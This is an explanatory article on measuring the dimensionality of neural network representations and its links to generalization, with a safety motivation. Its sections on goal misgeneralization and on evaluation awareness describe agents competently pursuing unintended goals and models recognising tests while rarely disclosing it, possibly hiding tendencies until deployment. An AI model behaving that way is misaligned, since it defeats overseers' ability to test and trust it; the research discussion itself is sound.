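# Representational dimensionality as a signal of capability and goal generalization in neural networks

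## Representations, generalization and goals

Representational dimensionality is the number of independent directions along which a neural network's internal activity varies across different inputs. Neuroscientists estimate it from recordings of animal brains, and machine-learning researchers from artificial networks. Both have linked it to generalization, the ability to respond correctly in situations that learning did not cover. It may also be useful in AI safety, because developers can compute it during training, and a change in it might be an early sign that the model has learned something its behaviour does not yet show.

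### Activity as points in space

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes a number, its activity, from the numbers it receives. In a layer with three units, an input such as a picture of a red circle produces three activities. These are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit, and that point is the layer's representation of the red circle. Real layers may have thousands of units, but the same definition applies. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) also describes the firing rates of a population of brain cells as a point in such a space.

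Suppose that the network sees four pictures, and that they land at these points:

- red circle: (1, 1, 1)
- red triangle: (3, 1, 1)
- blue circle: (1, 3, 1)
- blue triangle: (3, 3, 1)

The third unit has the same activity for every picture, so the points form a flat square. They vary along two directions, one for shape and one for colour, so the representation has dimension two even though the layer has three units. Rotating the square in space can make every unit respond to a mixture of shape and colour, as most recorded neurons do, without changing the dimension.

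The simplest way to get information out of such a layer is a linear readout. It multiplies each unit's activity by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold, which divides the space in two with a flat plane. Here the weights (1, 0, 0) with a threshold of 2 separate triangles from circles, and the weights (0, 1, 0) separate blue from red. Researchers often train a linear readout, then called a linear probe, on a network's activity to find out whether it contains some piece of information. A successful probe shows that the information is available in the activity, but not that the network uses it. Jazayeri and Ostojic give the same warning about brains.

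A linear readout of the flat square cannot solve every task. One it cannot solve is answering yes to the red circle and the blue triangle and no to the other two, a pattern called exclusive or. The activities of the "yes" pair add up to (4, 4, 2), and so do those of the "no" pair, so the two pairs have the same total score whatever the weights. Both members of one pair therefore cannot score above the threshold while both members of the other score below it. If the third unit's activity for the blue triangle is raised from 1 to 3, the points no longer fit in a plane, the dimension is three, and the weights (−1, −1, 2) with a threshold of −1 solve the task.

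### Few directions or many

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, drew four possible layouts of four conditions in the activity of three neurons. If the conditions are four pictures that combine two shapes with two colours, they can be split evenly in three ways: by shape, by colour, or by the exclusive-or of the two.

| Layout of the four points | Independent directions | Even splits open to a linear readout | Does a shape readout trained on red pictures work on blue ones? |
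|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, one per shape | 1 | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Flat square | 2 | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Square with one corner lifted | 3 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Random positions | 3 | 3 of 3 | At chance |

The two clusters show why few directions can be useful. Because this layer discards colour, a readout trained only on red pictures also works on blue ones, though no readout can recover the colour. People rely on this sort of transfer all the time. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* gives the example of a shopper who judges whether an unfamiliar fruit, such as a pear, is ripe from experience with a similar one, such as an apple.

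Placing the pictures at random positions shows the advantage of using many directions. Each picture has a distinct position, so a readout can learn any grouping of them, and the network can take on a new task over the same pictures just by changing the readout's weights. This flexibility matters more as the number of conditions grows. Eight conditions can already be split evenly in 35 ways, and the share of even splits that a perfectly regular, low-dimensional layout supports can fall exponentially as conditions are added. However, with random positions, training a readout on red pictures doesn't help it classify blue ones, because their points are equally likely to fall on either side of its dividing plane.

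*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) treats low- and high-dimensional representations as two ends of a range with useful compromises in between, and research has found advantages at both ends. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) reports that monkeys' neural activity became lower-dimensional as they mastered a single rule. In artificial vision, *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* reports that higher-dimensional networks generalized better to new categories. The best dimensionality also depends on the amount of data. In a mathematical model from *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026), low dimensionality is best when unlabelled pretraining data are plentiful and labelled examples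 of the later task are scarce, while higher dimensionality helps when pretraining data are limited.

The lifted corner has three dimensions, like the random layout, and allows the same splits, but only the lifted corner's shape rule carries over to blue pictures. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues found a surprisingly wide range of distorted layouts that keep both the splits and the generalization. Whether a rule will generalize therefore depends on how the points are arranged along the directions, not only on how many directions there are.

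"Dimension" also has more than one legitimate meaning. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, compares neural activity to a paper crane, a two-dimensional sheet folded into a three-dimensional shape. He gives the example of grid cells, neurons in the rat brain that track the animal's location. The activity of more than a hundred of these cells spans about six linear directions, but it lies on a doughnut-shaped surface where two coordinates locate any point. Both numbers are correct, so a reported dimension is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

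### Keeping an ability, losing the goal

Inputs to a model are in-distribution when they resemble its training data and out-of-distribution when they differ from that data in some stated respect. A model that still performs a task well out-of-distribution has generalized its capability. For an agent, which is a system that acts to achieve some result, it also matters what the system will use the capability for.

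The standard illustration uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced as a test of generalization. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on many varied levels until they played well, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this failure to generalize the intended goal, despite generalizing the ability to navigate, goal misgeneralization, meaning competent pursuit of an unintended objective outside the training distribution.

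Success rates can hide this failure because an agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins on the way. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, repeated the test, and the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive.

The agents' behaviour is consistent with a goal of either moving right or reaching the wall at the end. To distinguish between the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through it in all 114 cases. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall. So two parts of the same trained system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

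An agent can fail out of distribution because it loses its capabilities or because it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both failures in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost capability and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and repeatedly incurred penalties.

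Langosco and colleagues turned this contrast into a formal test, which compares two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes. The first, p_agt(τ), assumes the path came from something that pursues a reward, and is averaged over many possible rewards. The second, p_dev(τ), assumes it came from a mechanism that optimizes nothing. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the intended reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that went to the goal's old location, and 0.0674 for one that had memorized a route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

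These definitions concern behaviour, and Shah and colleagues state that theirs does not require the model to have an internal representation of a goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe the same failure as a mismatch between the training goal and the AI's internal representation of its goal. This difference matters for detecting goals in a network's activity. An agent may act as if it had a goal while nothing inside it corresponds neatly to that goal, in which case measuring its representations may reveal little about the goal.

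### Why training behaviour is not enough

Goal misgeneralization is possible because good behaviour in training can fit several goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a version of this. A level is distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there can lose a substantial amount of the true reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, let total reward per level range from 0 to 1, and suppose that training stops at some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training may end with that policy. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how often, which depends on what is easy for a network to learn.

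Developers can correct the problem when they know where the goals lead to different behavior. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that developers can avoid the problem with a different training objective, in which an adversary seeks out the levels where the agent falls furthest short. That guarantee assumes that developers can train on levels that distinguish the goals and reward the agent correctly there. When they cannot, or when they have not noticed the ambiguity, evidence from inside the network would be valuable.

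Another reason to study a language model's internal representations is that they can include situational knowledge, which is what the model represents about its own circumstances. Most papers call this situational awareness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a simple test in which a prompt asks for German from an AI and English from anyone else. A model that can apply the fact that it is an AI answers in German. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) distinguishes five levels of situational knowledge: recognising that one is an AI, telling a test from real use, knowing about one's own training, reasoning about how one's outputs will affect one's future, and predicting one's own behaviour.

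Evaluation awareness is the part of a model's situational knowledge that concerns whether it is being tested. *AwarenessBench* (2026) warns that a model that recognizes an evaluation could conceal tendencies that would appear only in deployment. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank analysis, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed any such awareness in 2.3% of interactions. Recognizing an evaluation need not involve self-knowledge, though. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that a model may recognize a public benchmark simply because it has memorized it.

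### A signal during training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Anyone who has them can run the same inputs through each one, record the activity and compute its dimension to see how it changes over training. Could these measurements reveal that a model has acquired an abstract goal or situational knowledge before this is visible in its behaviour? An abstract goal here means one that stays the same across situations, such as getting the coin wherever it lies.

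An example from Shah and colleagues shows why an early signal of an agent's goal might be useful. Their agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. It moved at random at first, and its reward rose as it learned to chop. Up to that point, chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible had required much the same behaviour. The agent then cut down every tree in most of its environments and spent a long period with almost no reward before it learned to spare the last few. The researchers could see the change by testing the agent's behaviour at several points in training, but they could identify its goal only from the deforestation itself.

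The dimension of a network's representations over training might track the model's capability, how its abilities generalize, or which goal it has learned. If dimension tracks capability, the curve would bend when the model gets better at its task. If it tracks generalization, the curve would bend when the model replaces many memorized cases with one rule. Evidence for one of these three relationships is not evidence for the others. In CoinRun, for example, "move right" is at least as simple and general a rule as "get the coin", and a network could organize its activity around either.

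Neural activity can reveal differences between animals that seem to behave the same way. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, recorded from two monkeys that performed the same task with equally high accuracy. On each trial a visual cue told the monkey to repeat its last choice or to switch. While the cue was on screen, a readout for its shape carried over to new conditions in one monkey, but a readout for the rule did not. The reverse was true in the other monkey. The researchers then re-examined the behaviour and found matching differences in reaction time that they had missed. This is encouraging for attempts to infer a strategy from neural activity, but the monkeys differed most clearly in which variable's readout carried over, and a measure of dimensionality does not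 include that information.

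## How the dimension of a representation is calculated

Researchers have several ways to put a number on the dimension of a representation, and a small example makes it easier to compare them. Let two variables, s and c, each take the value −1 or 1. They could stand for shape and colour. A layer of three units responds to each of the four combinations with the activities

(s, c, h·s·c)

The first unit follows s and the second follows c. The third follows their product, which is 1 when s and c match and −1 when they differ, so this unit encodes their exclusive-or. The number h sets how strongly the third unit responds. At h = 0 the four points form a flat square. As h increases, two opposite corners of the square rise and the other two drop, until at h = 1 the points form a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid whose four corners are all equally far apart.

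### Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix

The calculation starts from an activity matrix with one row for each input and one column for each unit. The first step is to subtract each unit's average activity, which moves the centre of the cloud of points to the origin. The second is to compute the covariance matrix, whose entry for a pair of units is the average, over all inputs, of the product of their centred activities. If F is the centred matrix for P inputs, the covariance matrix is FᵀF/P. In the example, the three units have variances of 1, 1 and h², and the covariance between any two units is zero.

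The eigenvalues of this matrix, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the variances of the cloud along a set of perpendicular directions. The first is the direction along which the cloud varies most, and each later direction captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. Finding these directions is called principal components analysis. Here the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and h².

The most literal measure of dimension is the rank, the number of eigenvalues above zero. It is 2 at h = 0 and 3 at any other value of h, even 0.001. In real data, noise makes nearly every eigenvalue slightly larger than zero, so the rank is not very informative. Some researchers count only the eigenvalues above a threshold, but Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, warn that the result can depend heavily on the threshold. In their tests, one such method appeared to find the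 right dimension every time, mainly because they already knew the answer and could tune the threshold to match it.

### Participation ratio, effective rank and decay

The participation ratio avoids a threshold by weighting each direction by its variance:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D, and a tiny extra eigenvalue barely changes it. In the example, it equals (2 + h²)² / (2 + h⁴), which is 2 for the square, 3 for the tetrahedron and about 2.45 at h = 0.5. A fractional value means the points vary less along some directions than others. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb for real data: if the ratio is 20, the 20 directions with the most variance typically account for 70–80% of the total.

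Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, use two other measures of the same eigenvalues. Effective rank, also called RankMe, starts from each eigenvalue's share of the total variance, pᵢ, and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

It also equals 2 for the square and 3 for the tetrahedron, but at h = 0.5 it is 2.62, slightly more than the participation ratio.

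The other measure, alpha-ReQ, describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. In many networks they roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i^α. When α is 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and when α is 2, it is a hundredth. A larger α means activity is concentrated in fewer directions. The example's three eigenvalues are too few to fit such a curve.

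The gap between participation ratio and effective rank can be much larger in a real layer than in the example. For a layer of 1,000 units whose eigenvalues follow a power law with α = 1, the participation ratio is about 34 and the effective rank about 180. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so it depends mostly on the largest ones, while effective rank gives more weight to the long tail of small ones. With 10,000 units and the same rate of decay, the two numbers rise to about 58 and 740, but α is still 1, which makes it convenient for comparing models of different widths. However, α is meaningful only if the eigenvalues follow a power law. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) point out in *IDEST* that this assumption fails when a representation collapses, meaning the network responds almost identically to every input.

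All three measures depend on how far activity moves, which may have little to do with how much information it carries. If s moved the activity ten times as far as c in the flat square, the eigenvalues would be 100 and 1, and the participation ratio would fall to 1.02. Without noise, a linear readout could still recover c perfectly. A network could therefore start encoding a new variable along a direction with little variance, and its participation ratio would barely change.

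Noise can have the opposite effect. If each unit in the flat square has independent noise with a variance of 0.25, the eigenvalues become 1.25, 1.25 and 0.25. The participation ratio then rises from 2 to 2.37, but the exclusive-or is no easier to read.

### Too few inputs or too few neurons

A set of N points can never span more than N − 1 directions, so 50 sentences cannot reveal more than 49, however many a language model uses. The participation ratio comes out too low well before it reaches this limit. Chun and colleagues found that, on average,

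1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

where P is the number of inputs and Q the number of recorded units. The approximation holds when all three numbers are large and no input or unit has much stronger activity than the others. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, a true ratio of 50 would come out at about 29.

Neuroscientists usually record a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region, so both P and Q matter to them. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit but usually have too few inputs, which could distort a comparison of checkpoints. With 50 inputs and a very wide layer, a doubling of the true ratio from 50 to 100 would look like a rise from 25 to 33. Running the same 50 inputs through every checkpoint makes the measurements comparable, but the measured rise is still much smaller than the true one.

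The error arises because the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio are both averages of products of several activities. In a small sample, many of these products contain the same input or the same unit twice where the formula requires two independent ones. Chun and colleagues propose leaving those products out and averaging over the rest. This removes the bias from the numerator and denominator separately, though dividing one by the other reintroduces a small bias. The method can also remove noise if researchers record the response to each input twice and take the factors of each product from different recordings. Noise that is independent between the two recordings then cancels out on average.

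In simulated data with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate was close to 50 across a wide range of sample sizes. The true value is unknown for brain recordings, so the researchers discarded more and more of the data to see how much each estimate changed. The corrected estimate changed least in recordings from mice, macaques and humans. They also tested Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they used only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was much too low. It still rose towards the middle layers and fell after them, but it didn't show finer differences between layers.

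### Ambient, embedding and intrinsic dimension

If s and c can take any value between −1 and 1, instead of only the two values each has had so far, the representation is a surface rather than four points. The surface is flat at h = 0 and saddle-shaped at h = 1. If the inputs cover the range evenly, the participation ratio rises from 2 for the flat surface to 2.58 for the saddle. However, the intrinsic dimension is 2 for both, because s and c are enough to locate any point on either surface.

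Perich distinguishes three kinds of dimension. The ambient dimension is the number of recorded neurons. The embedding dimension is the number of linear directions needed to contain their activity. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface that the activity lies on. For the rat grid cells, the ambient dimension is more than a hundred, the embedding dimension is about six, and the intrinsic dimension is two. The two coordinates on the doughnut accurately gave the animal's position, while the doughnut's shape in six dimensions affects how other brain regions might use the activity.

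Perich argues that some apparent disagreements about whether brain activity is high- or low-dimensional arise because researchers use one word for these different quantities. He imagines a recording of 1,000 neurons in which reconstructing the activity that matters for behaviour takes 900 principal components. The embedding dimension is high, but the activity could still lie on a simpler surface within that space. He also notes that many early findings of low dimension came from tightly controlled laboratory tasks, which limit how much neural activity varies. A low value may therefore reflect a narrow choice of inputs, as it could for a network tested on very similar prompts.

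Strictly speaking, intrinsic dimension is a property of the surface that the data came from, not of the finite set of data points. Binnie and colleagues explain that a sufficiently winding curve can pass through any finite set of points, so by that standard every data set would be one-dimensional. Estimating the surface's dimension therefore requires assumptions about how smooth it is and how the points are spread over it.

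### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

The most common estimators use the distances from each point to its closest neighbours. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which needs only two distances per point. It uses the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and r₂ is the distance to the second nearest.

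The ratio μ depends on dimension because the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius. If the points around a given point have constant density out to its second neighbour, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The probability that r₁ is less than r₂/x, and so that μ is greater than x, is therefore 1/x^d, whatever the density. The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.07 in ten, because most of a ten-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface and the two neighbours tend to be almost equally far away.

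To apply TwoNN, one calculates the ratio μ for every point and, for each value of μ, the share of points with a larger ratio. A plot of −ln(share) against ln μ should be a straight line through the origin, with a slope equal to the dimension. The slope was 2.01 for 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many extreme points, it was only 6.05, because a few very large ratios tilted the line. Facco and colleagues got 22.16 after discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios, and they adopted this step as standard practice.

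Maximum-likelihood estimators use more neighbours. The best-known version, by Levina and Bickel, finds the distances r₁ to r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours and calculates

1/d = average of ln(r_k/r_j) for j = 1 to k − 1

Each point gives its own estimate of d. Binnie and colleagues recommend combining these with the harmonic mean, which averages the values of 1/d and takes the reciprocal, because the ordinary mean can be far too high when k is small. A larger k reduces random error but extends the neighbourhood to places where the surface may curve or the density may change.

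The choice of neighbours also sets the scale of the measurement. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a plane and added very slight noise in 20 other directions. TwoNN gave the correct dimension, 2, on subsets of about 1,000 points. In larger subsets, neighbours were closer together, so the noise became significant compared with the distances between them and the estimate rose. Facco and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with subsets of different sizes and looking for a range over which the result is stable. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) presents an estimator, Gride, that changes the scale by using the ratio of distances to neighbours farther away than the first two, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

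More data can thus make an estimate worse. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) likewise finds that extra samples may not help. It also reports that small amounts of noise can overwhelm the structure in small neighbourhoods, while the curvature of the surface distorts the estimate in large ones.

### Spanning trees and the helix test

Another estimator uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight links that connects all the points. Suppose n points cover a square. The typical gap between neighbours is proportional to 1/√n and the tree has n − 1 links, so its total length grows roughly as √n. In d dimensions the length grows as n to the power (d − 1)/d. Researchers measure the tree for subsets of increasing size and plot the logarithm of its length against the logarithm of n. If the slope is m, then

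d = 1/(1 − m)

On a curve, adding points between existing ones hardly changes the tree's length, so m is about 0 and d is 1.

Mordacq and colleagues compared the three estimators on up to 200 evenly spaced points along a helix, a curve shaped like a coil spring, which has dimension 1. As they added points, the spanning-tree estimate approached 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate did not, and the TwoNN estimate diverged to infinity. TwoNN failed because nearly every point on the helix has one neighbour on each side at the same distance, so μ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the fitted line becomes vertical. The formula assumes that points are placed at random, which produces a mixture of small and large gaps.

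This could matter in practice because some training methods deliberately spread a network's representations out evenly. Mordacq and colleagues make this argument about self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data, for instance by matching two altered versions of the same picture. They also favour spanning trees for their resistance to noise, but the evidence for this is mixed. Binnie and colleagues found that an equivalent estimator tended to overestimate the dimension of noisy data.

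High dimensions are hard to estimate with almost any method. A small error e in the spanning-tree slope changes the estimate from the true dimension d to d/(1 − e·d). If e is 0.01, a dimension of 2 is estimated as 2.04, but a dimension of 50 is estimated as 100. Neighbour-based methods have trouble because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its edge, where points lack neighbours on one side. In a 50-dimensional ball, for example, 99.5% of the volume is in the outer tenth of the radius.

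In the benchmarks of Binnie and colleagues, most estimators worked well in low dimensions but did worse above about six, and they usually underestimated the dimension. Overestimates were common on data made from rotation matrices, however, so no single correction factor would work for all data. No estimator did consistently well on the curved data sets. A reported fall in a network's intrinsic dimension from 20 to 15 is therefore more convincing if a second kind of estimator also shows it.

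### What a linear readout can do

Calculating eigenvalues and neighbour distances requires no information about what the inputs mean. Other measures test linear readouts on labelled conditions, such as the four combinations of s and c. Fascianelli and colleagues prefer these measures because they relate to identifiable variables and researchers can check them on trials not used to train the readout.

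Shattering dimension, as Bernardi and colleagues define it, is the average accuracy of a linear readout over every way of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. It is an accuracy rather than a count of directions, and it usually falls between 0.5, which is chance, and 1. On the flat square, a linear readout is perfect for the divisions by s and by c but at chance for the exclusive-or, so the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83. For any h above 0, the third unit provides the exclusive-or, and without noise the score is 1.

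When there is noise, the accuracy of a readout depends on the size of h. If the noise on each unit has a standard deviation of 0.5, a readout of the exclusive-or is right about 84% of the time at h = 0.5 but only 58% at h = 0.1. Sixteen conditions can be divided into two equal groups in 6,435 ways, most of which don't correspond to a meaningful variable. A high average accuracy across these divisions therefore shows that the representation is flexible, but not which variables are important to the network.

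Parallelism concerns a single variable. At c = 1, changing s from −1 to 1 moves the activity by (2, 0, 2h). At c = −1, the same change moves it by (2, 0, −2h). The parallelism of s is the cosine of the angle between these two arrows:

parallelism = (1 − h²)/(1 + h²)

The cosine of the angle between the arrows is 1 for the square, where they point the same way, and 0 for the tetrahedron, where they are at right angles. At h = 0.5, the cosine is 0.6.

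Cross-condition generalization tests whether this alignment is enough for a readout to transfer. If a readout of s is trained on the two points at c = 1, the plane halfway between them has weights (1, 0, h) and a threshold of 0. Those two points score 1 + h² and −(1 + h²), while the two points at c = −1, which were not used in training, score 1 − h² and −(1 − h²). As long as h is less than 1, the readout classifies both new points correctly, though with a smaller margin for noise. The ratio of the new margin to the old one equals the parallelism. At h = 1 the new points fall on the dividing plane, so the readout performs at chance on them.

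| | h = 0 | h = 0.5 | h = 1 | h = 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2 | 2.45 | 3 | 2.45 |
| Effective rank | 2 | 2.62 | 3 | 2.70 |
| Shattering dimension | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parallelism of s | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy for s, trained at c = 1 and tested at c = −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

At h = 0.5 the representation is partly abstract and high-dimensional enough to allow every division. The last column shows why we cannot tell from dimension alone whether a variable will generalize. At h = 1.58 the participation ratio is the same as at h = 0.5, but the readout gets every new case wrong. The exclusive-or has become the strongest signal in the layer, and the participation ratio does not depend on which variable lies along which direction.

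A similar trade-off appears when conditions vary continuously. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* gives the example of points on a ring. If the ring lies flat, a readout trained to separate the top from the bottom on the left side also works on the right side. Bending the ring out of its plane raises its effective dimension and makes the readout less accurate on the right.

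A readout can do worse than chance on new conditions in real recordings as well. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* describes a task in which people pursued prey on a screen. A readout trained to tell whether a person was on the left or the right scored 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey the person had chosen. For the prey not chosen, it scored 0.32, reliably below chance (0.5). The brain activity still contained that prey's position, but along a partly reversed direction, so the low score was not simply a failure to generalize.

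High parallelism usually predicts good cross-condition generalization, but generalization can be poor even when parallelism is high. Suppose a single unit has activity s + 3c. Changing s always moves the activity in the same direction, so parallelism is 1. At c = 1 the activity is 4 or 2, and a readout learns a threshold of 3. At c = −1 the activity is −2 or −4, both below the threshold, so the readout gives the same answer for both and is right half the time. Parallelism does not account for such shifts or for noise. It also depends on how the points are paired. Bernardi and colleagues try every pairing and report the highest cosine, which for the last column of the table would be 0 instead of −0.43.

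To check that the measures could identify variables a network had learned, Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8. It learned to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Linear readouts of its last hidden layer could recover all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two equal groups, and the shattering dimension was 0.96. Ordinary readout accuracy therefore could not have singled out the two trained variables, but only those two had cross-condition generalization significantly above chance. The researchers already knew which variables to look for and had labels for every digit, and it is harder to find a variable that nobody has thought to label.

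These scores also need suitable baselines. For shattering dimension, *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffles the labels and retrains the readout to measure how well it does when the labels are unrelated to the activity. For parallelism and cross-condition generalization, it keeps the labels but randomly reorders the units, separately for each condition. This preserves the set of activity values in each condition but removes any coding direction that the conditions shared. A score well above this second baseline is evidence that a variable is encoded consistently across conditions, not just readable within each one.

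Rotating the cloud of points leaves all of these measures unchanged, whether they rely on eigenvalues, distances or readouts. As Ostojic and Fusi explain, the measures therefore cannot show how the encoding of variables is distributed across individual neurons. A layer with one unit for s and another for c gets the same scores as a layer in which every unit responds to a mixture of both. To tell the two layers apart, researchers have to compare the columns of the activity matrix and see whether the units fall into groups with similar responses.

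## Theory of when low or high dimension helps generalization

Many neurons, like the third unit in the four-point example, respond to a particular combination of variables, such as a loud sound with a dim light. They therefore add a dimension that a weighted sum of the same variables would not. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti call this property nonlinear mixed selectivity in *Why neurons mix* (2016) and argue that complex behaviour depends on it.

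### Mixing variables makes more rules learnable

Suppose two variables each take k values, giving k² conditions. Neurons that respond to only one of the variables span at most k − 1 directions, so two specialized populations, one for each variable, together span at most 2k − 2. Neurons with diverse nonlinear mixtures of the variables can put all k² conditions in independent positions, which takes k² − 1 directions. Fusi and colleagues count the offset from the origin as one more dimension, which gives totals of 2k − 1 and k². If k is 10, specialized neurons span at most 18 directions and mixed ones up to 99.

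With D independent directions, a linear readout can produce every yes-or-no labelling of D + 1 points that span them. There are 2^(D+1) of these labellings, so each extra direction doubles the number. For the 100 conditions above, mixed neurons allow all 2^100 labellings, about 10^30. By a standard counting theorem, 18 directions allow fewer than one in ten billion of these.

The specialized neurons still contain all the information about both variables, but a linear readout can't compute most combinations from it. Fusi and colleagues also point out that a layer of nonlinear units with random weights produces mixing without any training.

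However, a readout that can learn almost any rule can also learn the wrong one from a few noisy examples. Fusi and colleagues imagine two neurons, one for each ear, that are used to judge which ear hears the louder sound. Only the difference between their activities matters, but the activities also vary together. A readout trained on six sounds may tilt its boundary to fit chance variation and then misjudge later sounds. If an earlier stage reduces the activity to the difference alone, the same six sounds are enough to place the boundary well.

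### How much data each extra dimension costs

A result about nearest neighbours gives a more general reason to prefer few dimensions. When N training examples cover a d-dimensional surface, the typical distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). If a network gets every training example right, and neither its output nor the correct answer can change quickly between nearby inputs, its error on the new input is at most proportional to that distance:

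error ≤ constant × N^(−1/d)

Halving this bound takes 2^d times as much data. That is 4 times as much in two dimensions, 1,024 times in ten and about a million times in twenty.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) prove the bound in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* under three assumptions. First, the loss, the network and the correct function are all Lipschitz, meaning there is a limit to how fast each can change. Second, the network fits its training data exactly. Third, training and test inputs are independent samples from the same surface. The third assumption means the bound applies only in-distribution, so it doesn't cover a CoinRun agent's behaviour once someone moves the coin.

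The thousandfold increase in data at d = 10 is also a worst case. Bahri and colleagues expect the error to shrink as N^(−2/d) or faster when the functions are very smooth, and typically as N^(−4/d) when the network makes a good piecewise-linear approximation. At N^(−4/d), halving the error in ten dimensions takes 5.7 times as much data. *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) explains the 4 in the related case where N is the number of parameters. A network built from linear pieces makes an error proportional to the square of each piece's width, and squaring this error to get the loss gives the fourth power. The paper also gives a simple example whose scaling this argument does not explain. In Bahri and colleagues' experiments, networks trained to imitate another network followed the 4/d rule, but the relationship was less clear on standard image data.

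The d in these formulas is intrinsic dimension, so a participation ratio or effective rank cannot replace it. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) derives a similar rate and confirms that it depends on the dimension of the set where the data lie, not the dimension of the surrounding space. It also cautions that the assumed limit on how fast a trained network's output changes may be restrictive, since the training procedure does not guarantee it.

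Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, apply the same idea to a layer inside a trained network. Leaving out smaller terms, their bound is

test error ≤ training error + L × constant × N^(−1/d)

where d is the intrinsic dimension of the layer's representation. L measures sensitivity, mainly how strongly the later layers magnify small differences in it. A layer can lower d by squeezing its points together, but the later layers may then have to magnify tiny differences to tell the points apart. Yu and colleagues tested this by narrowing one layer of a six-layer image classifier from 100 units to 10. The intrinsic dimension fell, but their estimate of the network's sensitivity rose, and generalization did not consistently improve.

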